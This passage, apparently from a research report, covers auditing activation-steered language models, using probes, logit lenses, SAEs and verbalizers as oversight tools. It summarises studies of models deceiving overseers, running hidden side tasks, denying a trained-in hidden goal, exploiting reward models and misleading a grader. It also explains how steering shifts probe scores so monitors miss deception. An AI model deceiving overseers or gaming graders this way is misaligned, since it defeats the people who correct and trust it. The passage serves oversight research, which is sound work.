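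Nguyen and colleagues point out that a mention doesn't prove that the text reflects the computation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that a monitor with full information about the task failed on reasoning about security flaws, despite causal evidence relevant to faithfulness. On factual questions with a hint from an authority, the monitor succeeded although no one had verified that the reasoning was faithful. An operator who steers for candour therefore needs to test both faithfulness and monitorability.

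### Whether models notice an injected vector

If a model could detect steering and say so, the transcript would at least show that there was an outside influence. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey made a vector for a word such as "dust" by recording the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average activations for other words. The prompt explained that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before naming the word, and then named it correctly.

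*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) asked open models a similar question. In one of them, it also removed a direction linked to refusing requests, based on the idea that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses true reports. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) trained seven open models to report injected vectors and tested them on new words.

| Model and condition | Injections reported | False alarms |
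|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20%, word named | 0 in 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect (Rivera and Africa) | 95.5% | 0% |

Before this training, Rivera and Africa's models reported at most 8.1% of injections. A model may carry a signal of the injection internally even when it denies noticing anything. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found this signal in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it faded in the last layers. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

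According to *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), small models can seem to detect injections when they are only more inclined to say "yes". In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), the vectors pushed answers towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount for a question about injected thoughts and a factual question whose answer is "no" (a correlation of 0.999). Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no such bias. According to a review in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald found that models can detect that something is unusual but often guess a common word when asked what it is.

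Most of these tests tell the model what to look for, which nobody does in ordinary use. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested real awareness of the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic, and it stopped and corrected itself in its written answer in 3.8% of cases. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a state representing pain, which changed a model's behaviour. The model reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

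Training a model to detect steering has drawbacks too. Rivera and Africa's detector caught vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors, but almost none of the others. Their vectors represented words, so it is unclear whether the detector would notice one that triggers or shortens reasoning. The trained models were also easier to steer towards wrong answers, by 4 to 25 points, and one model's GSM8K score fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

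Asking a steered model to explain its answer can even mislead the reader further. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when Lindsey added a "bread" vector to the activations before it. A steered model might similarly accept an answer that came from the vector as its own and offer its own reasons for it.

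### What a reader can still infer

A reader can check a calculation regardless of what caused the model to write it. If a steered model solves the problem about the pens by writing "84, 69, 23", the reader can do the three sums and confirm the answer without trusting the model. When the model decides whether to approve a payment, the reader can still check each reason it gives, but a vector may have influenced which reasons it included, so the argument could be one-sided even if every statement in it is true.

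Contradictions between the reasoning and the answer are useful because they suggest that something other than the written steps decided the answer. If a model admits that it took a shortcut, that is still a good reason to investigate. But if the operator has steered the model to mention possible influences, the investigator should check its actions for signs that it really took the shortcut.

How much the text explains also depends on when the vector was active. An Alignment Forum post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, argues that reasoning that omits an influence is often more than an after-the-fact justification. This fits a vector added only at the first token, which nudges the model into a way of answering. The model may then depend on the steps it writes, as it seems to on GSM8K. A vector added at every token can instead keep pushing towards a particular answer until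 the last word. Both methods could produce the same transcript, so a reader needs the operator's record of which tokens were steered to judge how far to rely on it.

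## Reading hidden states in place of text

A steered model may write no reasoning, or reasoning that doesn't explain its answer, but it still computes activations for every token, and its operator can record them. A three-token answer from Llama-3.1-8B produces 393,216 numbers (32 layers × 4,096 dimensions × 3 tokens), which a person can't interpret unaided. Four kinds of tool turn these numbers into something people or monitors can use.

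| Tool | Input | Output | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One activation | A score for every token in the vocabulary | Nothing beyond the model |
| Probe | One or more activations | A score for one property | Labelled examples of the property |
| SAE features | One activation | Thousands of feature values, most of them zero | A trained SAE and a meaning for each feature |
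| Activation verbalizer | One activation | A few short passages of text | Two specially trained copies of the model |

### Intermediate results in the logit lens

The logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an activation, needs only one multiplication:

scores = W_U h

Here W_U is the matrix that the model uses to score tokens after its top layer.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports the most encouraging result for a model that skips its written steps. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3 problems that required adding two facts, with ten dots in place of the usual reasoning. The lens recovered the intermediate values from the activations at the dots. When the model got a problem wrong, the lens could show where the computation had failed. For the problem about the pens, this would be like finding "84" and "69" in the activations of a model that wrote only dots and "23".

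The lens can also show that an answer came before the reasoning. In an example from *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B had to think step by step about a landmark in Australia and name the country's capital. At the question mark, the lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34 onwards, before the model had written "Australia", the step meant to lead to the answer. The landmark was outside Canberra, so the lens wasn't just picking up the landmark's location.

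The lens decodes a lower layer as if it stored information in the form the output layer expects, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that lower layers may organise it very differently. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small adjustment for each layer, which brings the decoded prediction closer to the model's final one. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trained one for each model on about 65 million tokens. Even a well-tuned lens can mislead. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. The studies of latent reasoning also found that a model does not necessarily use a result that researchers can decode from it.

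The output is also a list of single tokens. It might contain "84", but it can't contain a statement that the model took 23 from an answer key.

### Probes and false alarms

A linear probe multiplies an activation by a list of weights and adds up the products:

s = w · h

The probe raises an alarm if s is above a threshold. Researchers learn w from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive replies, and choose the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

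*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that in 2025, probes trained on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive detected new cases of strategic deception with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results since then in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contained a statement it had reason to know was false. Some of the probes were small neural networks that combined activations from six layers and many tokens.

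In the main test, agents did an ordinary job while following an instruction to carry out a hidden side task. After each tool call, the researchers' software inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor. When false alarms were limited to 1% of honest steps, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

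Those monitors could read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The comparison is therefore relevant to a steered model that writes no reasoning, but it doesn't show that a probe can replace a monitor that reads a chain of thought. The probes may also have had an unfair advantage, because the hidden instruction was in the agent's prompt, which affected its activations, and the text monitors never saw that prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues reduced this problem by counting the steps before the side task began as honest, although the instruction was already present. They also set the thresholds on the test data, so the catch rates may be slightly too high.

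A probe can have a high AUROC but a poor catch rate, because AUROC covers every possible threshold and an operator can use only those strict enough to limit false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested simpler linear probes on agents that falsified, concealed or equivocated about what they had done. The table compares its results with those for a model from *Telling FIBS* that researchers had trained to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, and deny doing so.

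| Test | AUROC | False alarms allowed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs denials, business customers | 0.997 | 2% | 94% |
| Bird Labs denials, free customers | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |
| Falsification by agents | 0.979 | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification by agents | 0.979 | 1% | 18.9% |
| All three kinds of agent deception | 0.943 | 2% | 35.9% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, a probe that checks every step would raise two false alarms on average during an honest 200-step run. If the errors were independent, about 87% of such runs would include at least one. An operator would need a much stricter threshold or a second monitor to review the alarms.

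The two Bird Labs rows show a less obvious weakness, which is that a probe's result can depend on the setting. The model promoted the company only to business customers, since the researchers had trained it to behave normally with free ones. When a free customer asked about the hidden goal, the model gave the same denial, but the probe almost never flagged it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in that context. Finding nothing in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, and steering may change the setting as much as a different customer does.

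Training can do worse damage. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study in which reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered probes' average AUROC outside their original domain to 0.376, even though the training never targeted the probes. A score below 0.5 means the probes tended to rank deceptive replies as more honest than honest ones. The information can still survive in the model. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained only on models following honest instructions scored near zero, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The examples used to train a probe also matter for ordinary models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of the training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing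 the best probe for each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108.

Probes also seem to benefit from the text they might replace. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could detect that a hint had changed a model's answer. Every probe did better when the written reasoning stayed in the context, in both model families where they tested this. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles and probed whether its final answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC rose as the model wrote, reaching about 0.94 by the end. A steered model that answers at once does not produce those later activations.

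The same work shows that a good probe does not necessarily make a good steering vector. Steering along directions linked to correctness did not consistently improve accuracy. In one of the better configurations, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 4 correct ones wrong.

### A feature for reasoning that hardly tracks reasoning

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, but they do have to work out what each feature means.

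The features can reveal where an answer came from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and told it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the tool was rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A reader of the transcript could only have guessed why, but the model's SAE features showed that it had worked out a number ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this had influenced the reply more than the tool's result.

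The obvious feature to watch in a steered model is the one the operator steers. He et al. tested how informative their Llama feature was when they did not steer it. On 200 GSM8K problems, they recorded the feature's highest value in the first 20 tokens of each answer, then compared these values between prompts and between correct and wrong answers.

| Comparison | Average value | Correlation | p-value |
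|---|---|---|---|
| CoT prompt and direct prompt | 0.10 and 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.006 |
| Correct and wrong answers, with CoT | 0.10 and 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.80 |
| Correct and wrong answers, direct | 0.00 and 0.02 | −0.06 | 0.40 |

He et al. call the first correlation, 0.14, a strong association. It is statistically significant, but the prompt accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the feature. With CoT, the feature's standard deviation was 0.41, four times its average, which suggests that it was off for most of the problems the model was reasoning through and would miss most cases if used to detect reasoning.

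The other two correlations are indistinguishable from zero. At best, the feature shows that the model entered a reasoning mode, and it carries no detectable information about whether the answer was right. A monitor would learn even less from it under steering, because if the operator raises the feature from 0 to 1.3, a reading of about 1.3 only confirms that the steering worked.

Other features may be more informative, but an SAE can lack a feature for what matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI auditor to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The SAE did not reliably help the auditor.

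### How a verbalizer learns to describe activations

An activation verbalizer produces sentences instead of scores. The best-known kind is part of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one where h was recorded, turns z back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

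error = ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to a smaller error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, with the original activation as its target.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. Both models therefore train first on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text that produced each activation. The researchers measure progress as the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of all training.

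This procedure does not check whether a description is true, but the descriptions have exposed things that models left out of their text. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value True. The verbalizer described this as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's text did not mention doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used an NLA to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test. They took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the NLA's descriptions mentioned a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Two of 50 coding sessions from actual use also met the standard, and both were about designing evaluations. But on a test where the model sometimes mentioned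 its suspicion, reading the text found more cases than the NLA did, probably because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

With access to an NLA, the auditor that investigated Haiku 3.5 could find the cause of the model's behaviour without searching its training data. The clue was often a description that mentioned known biases in reward models.

### Whether verbalizers recover the missing steps

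Without the written reasoning, a reader needs to know the steps the model took, not just the theme. To test whether a verbalizer can supply those steps, researchers gave three open models about 900 competition mathematics problems, made them answer immediately, and verbalized the activation at the last token before the answer. The results below are for the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each solved 45.

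| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, somewhere | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, singled out from other numbers | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Some hint of a route to the answer | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

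These verbalizers sometimes recover part of the reasoning, but not reliably. They do worst on wrong answers, where a reader most needs to see the steps. Only 6% of Gemma's descriptions and 3% of Llama's contained even a hint of a mistake that might explain a wrong answer.

Some of the apparent reasoning may also be invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote ten made-up descriptions of each activation from the problem statement alone, and the reconstructor did as well with the best of the ten as with the real description. The reconstructions were also too coarse for arithmetic. When the researchers changed only the price of a can of soup in one problem, all three NLAs were further from the true activation, on average, than always guessing the average activation would have been. A description is therefore poor evidence that a model computed 84 rather than 81. The researchers tested open NLAs, and Anthropic's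 might do better.

A related tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the oracle is trained on questions with known answers. An auditor can therefore ask it how the model solved a problem, but the question also gives the oracle more material for a plausible story. When an oracle for Qwen3-8B received activations from the problem text, it often produced a convincing solution with the right answer. It did so just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong, so the oracle was probably solving the problem itself.

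*How robust are natural language autoencoders* replaced the initial summaries with deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, the NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. In the normal NLA, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. A low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that a description means what it seems to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Researchers can check such claims against the text the model was processing, but they can't check claims about its reasoning in the same way.

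### Descriptions of a monitor compared with its own reasoning

Written reasoning also did better than verbalizations in a test of three small open models that judged whether coding agents had cheated. The researchers verbalized the activations of these monitors, not of the agents, to find out whether a monitor had detected signs of cheating that its verdict left out.

Descriptions taken at evenly spaced points in a transcript were mostly about the format of the text. On one task, the descriptions were nearly the same for a run that cheated and a run that didn't, because both mentioned command-line tools and lists of output. The descriptions were more useful when the researchers asked the monitor whether the agent had cheated and verbalized the activation at the monitor's answer. A simple classifier trained on these descriptions beat the monitor's stated verdict on all but one dataset.

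The monitor's own chain of thought revealed more of the missed cheating than the descriptions did, though the descriptions revealed some cases that the chain of thought did not. A probe on the same activations did best overall. An operator who still has written reasoning could therefore improve oversight by adding a verbalizer, but would weaken it by replacing the text with one.

Compute also limits the use of verbalizers. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so covering a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would require generating 5 million tokens. Covering a steered model's three-token answer at one layer takes negligible compute, but the answer contains only three activations to describe.

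### The shift that steering adds

All these tools except the plain logit lens are trained on ordinary activations, which steered activations are not. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under realistic assumptions about the model, that adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt could have produced. The proof doesn't show that this difference matters in practice, but *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found in experiments that adding a vector made outputs less like the model's natural ones than steering within the region where activations normally lie.

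The effect on a linear probe at the steered layer is easy to calculate. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the score becomes

w · (h + αv) = w · h + αw · v

The second term doesn't depend on the question, so every score moves by the same amount. Suppose the probe has weights w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an alarm threshold of 1.0, and the steering vector is v = (0.5, 0.25, −1) with α = 2. Every score then shifts by 2 × (0.30 + 0.20 + 0) = 1.0.

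| | Activation before steering | Score, unsteered | Score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | (0.5, 0.4, 1.0) | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| Deceptive reply | (1.0, 0.9, 0.2) | 1.32 | 2.32 |

The probe flags only the deceptive reply without steering, but flags both replies with it. If α were −2, the deceptive reply would score 0.32 and the probe would miss it. Both changes could occur without the model becoming any more or less honest.

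The shift can be mistaken for successful steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) studied a family of probes derived from the difference between two groups' average activations. They found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment is not the best one for steering it. But for every probe in this family, w · v is positive when v is the difference of averages for the same property. Steering a model towards truthfulness therefore always raises the probe's truthfulness score at that layer, even if the model's answers become no more truthful, so the operator needs to test the answers separately.

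Recalibrating the threshold is the simplest remedy. In the example, raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 restores the original result exactly. In practice, an operator would run the steered model on cases known to be honest and set the threshold so that only 1% of them trigger an alarm. At the steered layer, this does not reduce accuracy, because steering shifts every score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the software steers only some answers, the operator needs two thresholds, because any single threshold that flags the unsteered deceptive reply (1.32) would also flag the steered honest reply (1.62).

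The operator could also remove the part of the vector that affects the probe:

v' = v − [(w · v) / (w · w)] w

This gives v' = (0.2, −0.15, −1), which makes the shift zero. The new vector may steer less well, and it removes the shift only for this probe at this layer.

Above the steered layer, the model's computations transform αv differently depending on the question, so the shift is no longer constant. A new threshold may not be enough, and the operator may have to retrain the probe on steered examples. A vector computed for each question, like those of Maraia and colleagues, causes the same problem at the steered layer itself.

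Reading activations below the steered layer avoids the shift. If the software adds a vector only at layer 19, the activations at layers 1 to 18 are the same as the unsteered model would compute for the same text, because later layers can affect earlier ones only through written tokens. A probe at layer 18 therefore keeps its original meaning, but it can't detect anything the vector causes in layers 19 to 32, where any extra unwritten reasoning in that pass would take place. The method suits properties the model represents early, such as whether a request is harmful. It can't be used if the operator steers every layer. These remedies follow from the arithmetic, and there seems to be no published test of how well they work on a steered model.

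Verbalizers have no threshold to adjust. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from recognising a test, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned tests more often or less often accordingly. The verbalizer therefore still worked on steered activations. But the researchers added the steering vectors at every layer, including the one they verbalized, so the descriptions may have reflected a change in what the model inferred about its situation, or just the vector itself.

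Indirect evidence comes from models with altered weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to models that researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) verbalized the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word for most models. An operator could likewise verbalize the difference between a steered and an unsteered run on the same question. At the steered layer the difference is just αv, so a later layer would show more about the vector's effect for that question.

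### Questions that activations can and cannot answer

Activations are better than text for finding out whether an answer existed before the reasoning, as with "Canberra". They are also better when the same statement can be true of one model and false of another. If two models both deny having a certain goal and one is lying, a reader can't tell which, but a probe can often separate them. Activations can also show that a model represents something it doesn't mention, such as a grader or a test.

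Probes are the most practical of these tools for live monitoring, because they add little computation and work on every step. They need a defined property and good examples of it, so an unfamiliar kind of misconduct may raise no alarm. Someone reading a chain of thought, however, can notice a plan that no one thought to look for.

No current tool can reliably reconstruct the steps behind a new answer or locate the step that went wrong. If a steered model answers 22 to the problem about the pens, the logit lens might reveal "81" and expose the faulty multiplication, but the multiplication could still be wrong if the lens revealed nothing. If the model answers 23, a probe might detect that it is hiding something, but an overseer would need a more specific and trustworthy description than verbalizers now produce to learn that it copied the number from the teacher's answer key.

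Activations also take far more storage than text. At two bytes per number, all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B produce about 262 kilobytes per token, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 2.6 gigabytes, while its text would need only tens of kilobytes. If no one saved the activations, investigators can recompute them from the transcript, but only with the same weights and steering settings. In the Hugging Face case, METR could not have recomputed them because it could not query the main model.

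## How to audit a steered system

Investigators can recompute a steered model's activations only if someone kept the weights and the steering settings, so an audit has to begin before anything goes wrong. No one seems to have published an audit of a complete steered system, but researchers have tried several parts of such an audit separately.

| Step | What it involves | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
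| 1. Record | Save the vector, its source and its settings, and log each use | Partly tried in research; a proposal for live services |
| 2. Compare | Run the same inputs with steering off, with steering on and with a random vector | Tried |
| 3. Measure | Test no-CoT capability and monitorability with steering on | Tried for vectors that make models mention hints; otherwise a proposal |
| 4. Look for side effects | Test honesty, refusals and calibration as well as accuracy | Tried mainly for accuracy and length |
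| 5. Re-run a sample | Repeat some requests with full written reasoning and compare the answers | Proposal |
| 6. Keep activations | Store enough for an investigator to examine an incident | Proposal |
| 7. Set limits | Decide in advance when the model must write its reasoning | Proposal |

### Recording the vector and its source

A transcript doesn't show whether a steering vector was active, so the operator has to log it. *Loss of Oversight*, UK AISI's report of May 2026, recommends that developers keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. In a LessWrong post about the report, its lead author, Jordan Taylor, lists logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight.

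One recent method would let an operator record what a vector is for as well as its numbers. *VERS* (Verbalize, Edit, Reconstruct, Steer; Vitenko, 2026) steers a reasoning model by editing plain-language descriptions of its activations, using the verbalizer and reconstructor of a natural language autoencoder.

Vitenko started from one correct solution by Qwen3-1.7B to a competition geometry problem. At 35 points in it, the next paragraph began with a sign of doubt such as "Wait" or "But". The verbalizer described the activation at each of these points, and the last paragraph of each description predicted what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with a fixed text that predicts a further step of the derivation. The reconstructor then turned both versions into activations, which gives a difference for each point:

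δ_i = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Here AR is the reconstructor's output. Vitenko scaled the 35 differences to length one, averaged them and scaled the result to length one again. This gives a single vector, N. As the model reasons about a new problem, the software adds N at paragraph breaks:

h' = h + α‖h‖N

‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as the activation. This stage does not use the verbalizer or the reconstructor.

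To repeat a run exactly, an auditor would need at least the following.

| Item | Value in Vitenko's main experiment |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode |
| Vector | N, a list of 2,048 numbers |
| Source | 35 points in one solution, with their descriptions and edits |
| Layer | 20 of 28 |
| Strength | α = 1, multiplied by the length of the activation |
| Timing | Paragraph breaks in the reasoning, from token 256 onwards |
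| Sampling | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, and the random seed |

Vitenko did not save the descriptions used to build the vector in the experiments. This did little harm, because a rebuilt vector pointed almost exactly the same way (a cosine of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). The wording of the replacement text mattered much more. Vectors built from five paraphrases of it had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.754. The operator therefore has to keep the exact text and the vector itself, because a log entry such as "edited to continue the derivation" would not be enough to recover the vector.

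For each request, the log should also list the token positions where the software added the vector. The list is short, so it takes up very little space.

The record also has to cover models trained on steered output. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on solutions the model had written under steering, and it then wrote 33% fewer tokens on new mathematics problems with no steering vector active. An auditor could trace the shorter style to its source only through the training records.

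### What a readable edit tells an auditor

An auditor can read Vitenko's edits and object to them. At one of the 35 points, the model had calculated an area of 624 where the problem gave 288, and had just detected the contradiction. In the original description, the expected next step was to question whether it had miscalculated. The edit replaced this with "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." So part of the vector comes from an edit that has the model carry on after finding a real error, which an auditor could not discover from the vector's 2,048 numbers alone.

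Single edits mostly did what their text described. An edit whose text predicted doubt raised the rate at which the model expressed doubt from 8.8% to 35.1% before an ordinary paragraph. An edit whose text predicted a further step lowered that rate from 96.5% to 74.2% before a paragraph that began with "Wait". Random vectors of the same length had little effect in either place.

The text describes the averaged vector less completely. In one comparison, N and an ordinary difference-of-averages vector each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, but N shortened the median reasoning by 55% and the other vector shortened it by 27%. N therefore has some effect besides removing doubt that the edit doesn't describe. Subtracting N reliably added doubt, but the vector Vitenko made by averaging the edits that predicted doubt did not.

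The autoencoder is also weakest on reasoning text, where it explained only 30% of the variance in activations, compared with 63% for web pages and chats. At least one description quoted a sentence that the model never wrote. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written texts would have produced an equally good vector without the verbalizer. An auditor should treat the edit as a record of what the operator intended, and run experiments to find out what the vector does.

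An auditor should use different tools from those that built the steering vector. Taylor's summary of *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers keep the most informative sources of evidence out of training so that they can serve as independent checks. The same reasoning applies to steering, because a verbalizer that produced the vector may repeat its own mistakes when it describes the steered activations.

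### Steering off, on and at random

Running the same inputs with α = 0 shows what the vector changed. Adding a random vector of the same size at the same places shows how much of that change any large disturbance would have caused. A plain instruction to be brief is worth testing as a fourth condition, because an operator who could get the same result with a prompt has little reason to use a vector that readers can't see.

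Vitenko ran all four on MATH500.

| Condition | Average tokens | Change in accuracy (points) | Paragraphs of doubt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 5,602 | (91.15% correct) | |
| VERS vector | 3,848 | −3.05 | 89% |
| Three random vectors | 5,896 to 6,030 | 0.00 to +0.35 | −5% to 33% |
| Prompt asking for concise solutions | 4,263 | −1.75 | 29% |

The random vectors made the text slightly longer, so the shortening is specific to N. But they sometimes removed a lot of doubt, so an auditor without a control might have attributed the whole 89% to N.

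The comparison with the prompt matters most for oversight. The prompt saved about three quarters as many tokens as the vector but kept 71% of the paragraphs of doubt, while the vector kept 11%. A monitor is most likely to find rejected alternatives and second thoughts in those paragraphs. The prompt also reduced accuracy less. On the full GSM8K test, the vector saved 46% of the tokens and the prompt saved 35%, so the case for steering depends on the additional 11 percentage points of token savings.

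Comparing finished texts doesn't show where the vector acted, because two runs can drift apart after one different word. An auditor can avoid this by feeding the steered transcript back through the model twice, with the vector on and off, and comparing the probability of each token that the model wrote:

d_t = log p_on(token t) − log p_off(token t)

One proposed audit is to replay a transcript with and without the vector and compare the probability of each word, which would map the vector's influence over the whole transcript. If "Therefore" had a probability of 0.60 with the vector and 0.05 without it, the vector made that word 12 times as likely. Vitenko used a similar replay on 789 steered answers for a narrower purpose, to test whether earlier additions of the vector still affected later tokens. Vitenko found little effect, with 99.1% of the later probabilities changing by less than a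 fifth.

### Capability and monitorability with the vector on

Test results from the unsteered model may not apply to the steered one, because a steering vector can bring out abilities that the unsteered model wasn't using. To measure what the steered model can do without written reasoning, the auditor should keep the vector active, give the model problems with increasing numbers of dependent steps, and require an immediate answer to each.

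To measure monitorability, the auditor can give one monitor only the agent's actions and another the actions and the reasoning, with steering off and then on. Suppose these are the catch rates at the same rate of false alarms:

| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Steering on | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

In this hypothetical example, steering removed two thirds of the benefit the monitor got from reading the text. If the monitor's catch rate from actions alone had also fallen, the steered model would have become more careful or more skilful in how it acted, which is a different problem.

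The auditor should repeat these measurements whenever the model, the vector or its strength changes. UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. *Loss of Oversight* also recommends that risk assessments include forecasts of these properties, so that a safety argument doesn't stop being valid without anyone noticing.

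### Side effects

A vector that works well on the problems used to develop it can still lower accuracy on others. On competition mathematics, the VERS vector lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 7.0 points at every model size from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Within MATH500, accuracy didn't fall on the easiest problems but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. Vitenko's results are consistent with the vector removing checks that hard problems need, but they don't rule out other kinds of damage.

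Making the steering more selective did not help. Vitenko used a probe that predicted fairly well whether a useful check was about to start (an AUROC of 0.84), and switched the vector off at those points. This made the model no more accurate than switching the vector off at the same share of points chosen at random, and it saved fewer tokens.

Two of the side effects would interfere with monitoring. On the competition problems, the smallest model switched to Chinese in 37% of its solutions, so a monitor that searched for English phrases would miss much of the reasoning. At α = 2 instead of its usual 1.5, the largest model reached its token limit in 39% of runs, which Vitenko attributes to repetitive loops.

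All of these tests used mathematics, so they can't show whether the vector affects honesty, refusals or calibration. All three are worth checking, because a vector that suppresses "Wait" might also suppress hesitation over a doubtful claim or a harmful request.

To test honesty, an auditor can ask the steered model questions that the unsteered model answers correctly and look for false answers, especially when the prompt includes an incentive to lie. To test refusals, the auditor needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, because steering could change the refusal rate for either. Publishing only the overall rates is safer, because details of which vectors weaken refusals would help people misuse the model.

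Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for each of 100 answers and 88 are right, it is well calibrated. If steering leaves the stated confidence at 90% but only 75 answers are right, users will trust the model too much. Losing written doubts makes this worse because readers can no longer use them to adjust their trust.

### Re-running a sample with written reasoning

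Asking a model for written reasoning only occasionally would catch little of its misconduct. Suppose the model handles a million requests, 200 of which involve serious misconduct. A monitor catches 80% of such cases when it can read the reasoning, and raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent requests.

| | All reasoning written | Random 5% re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the monitor can read | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
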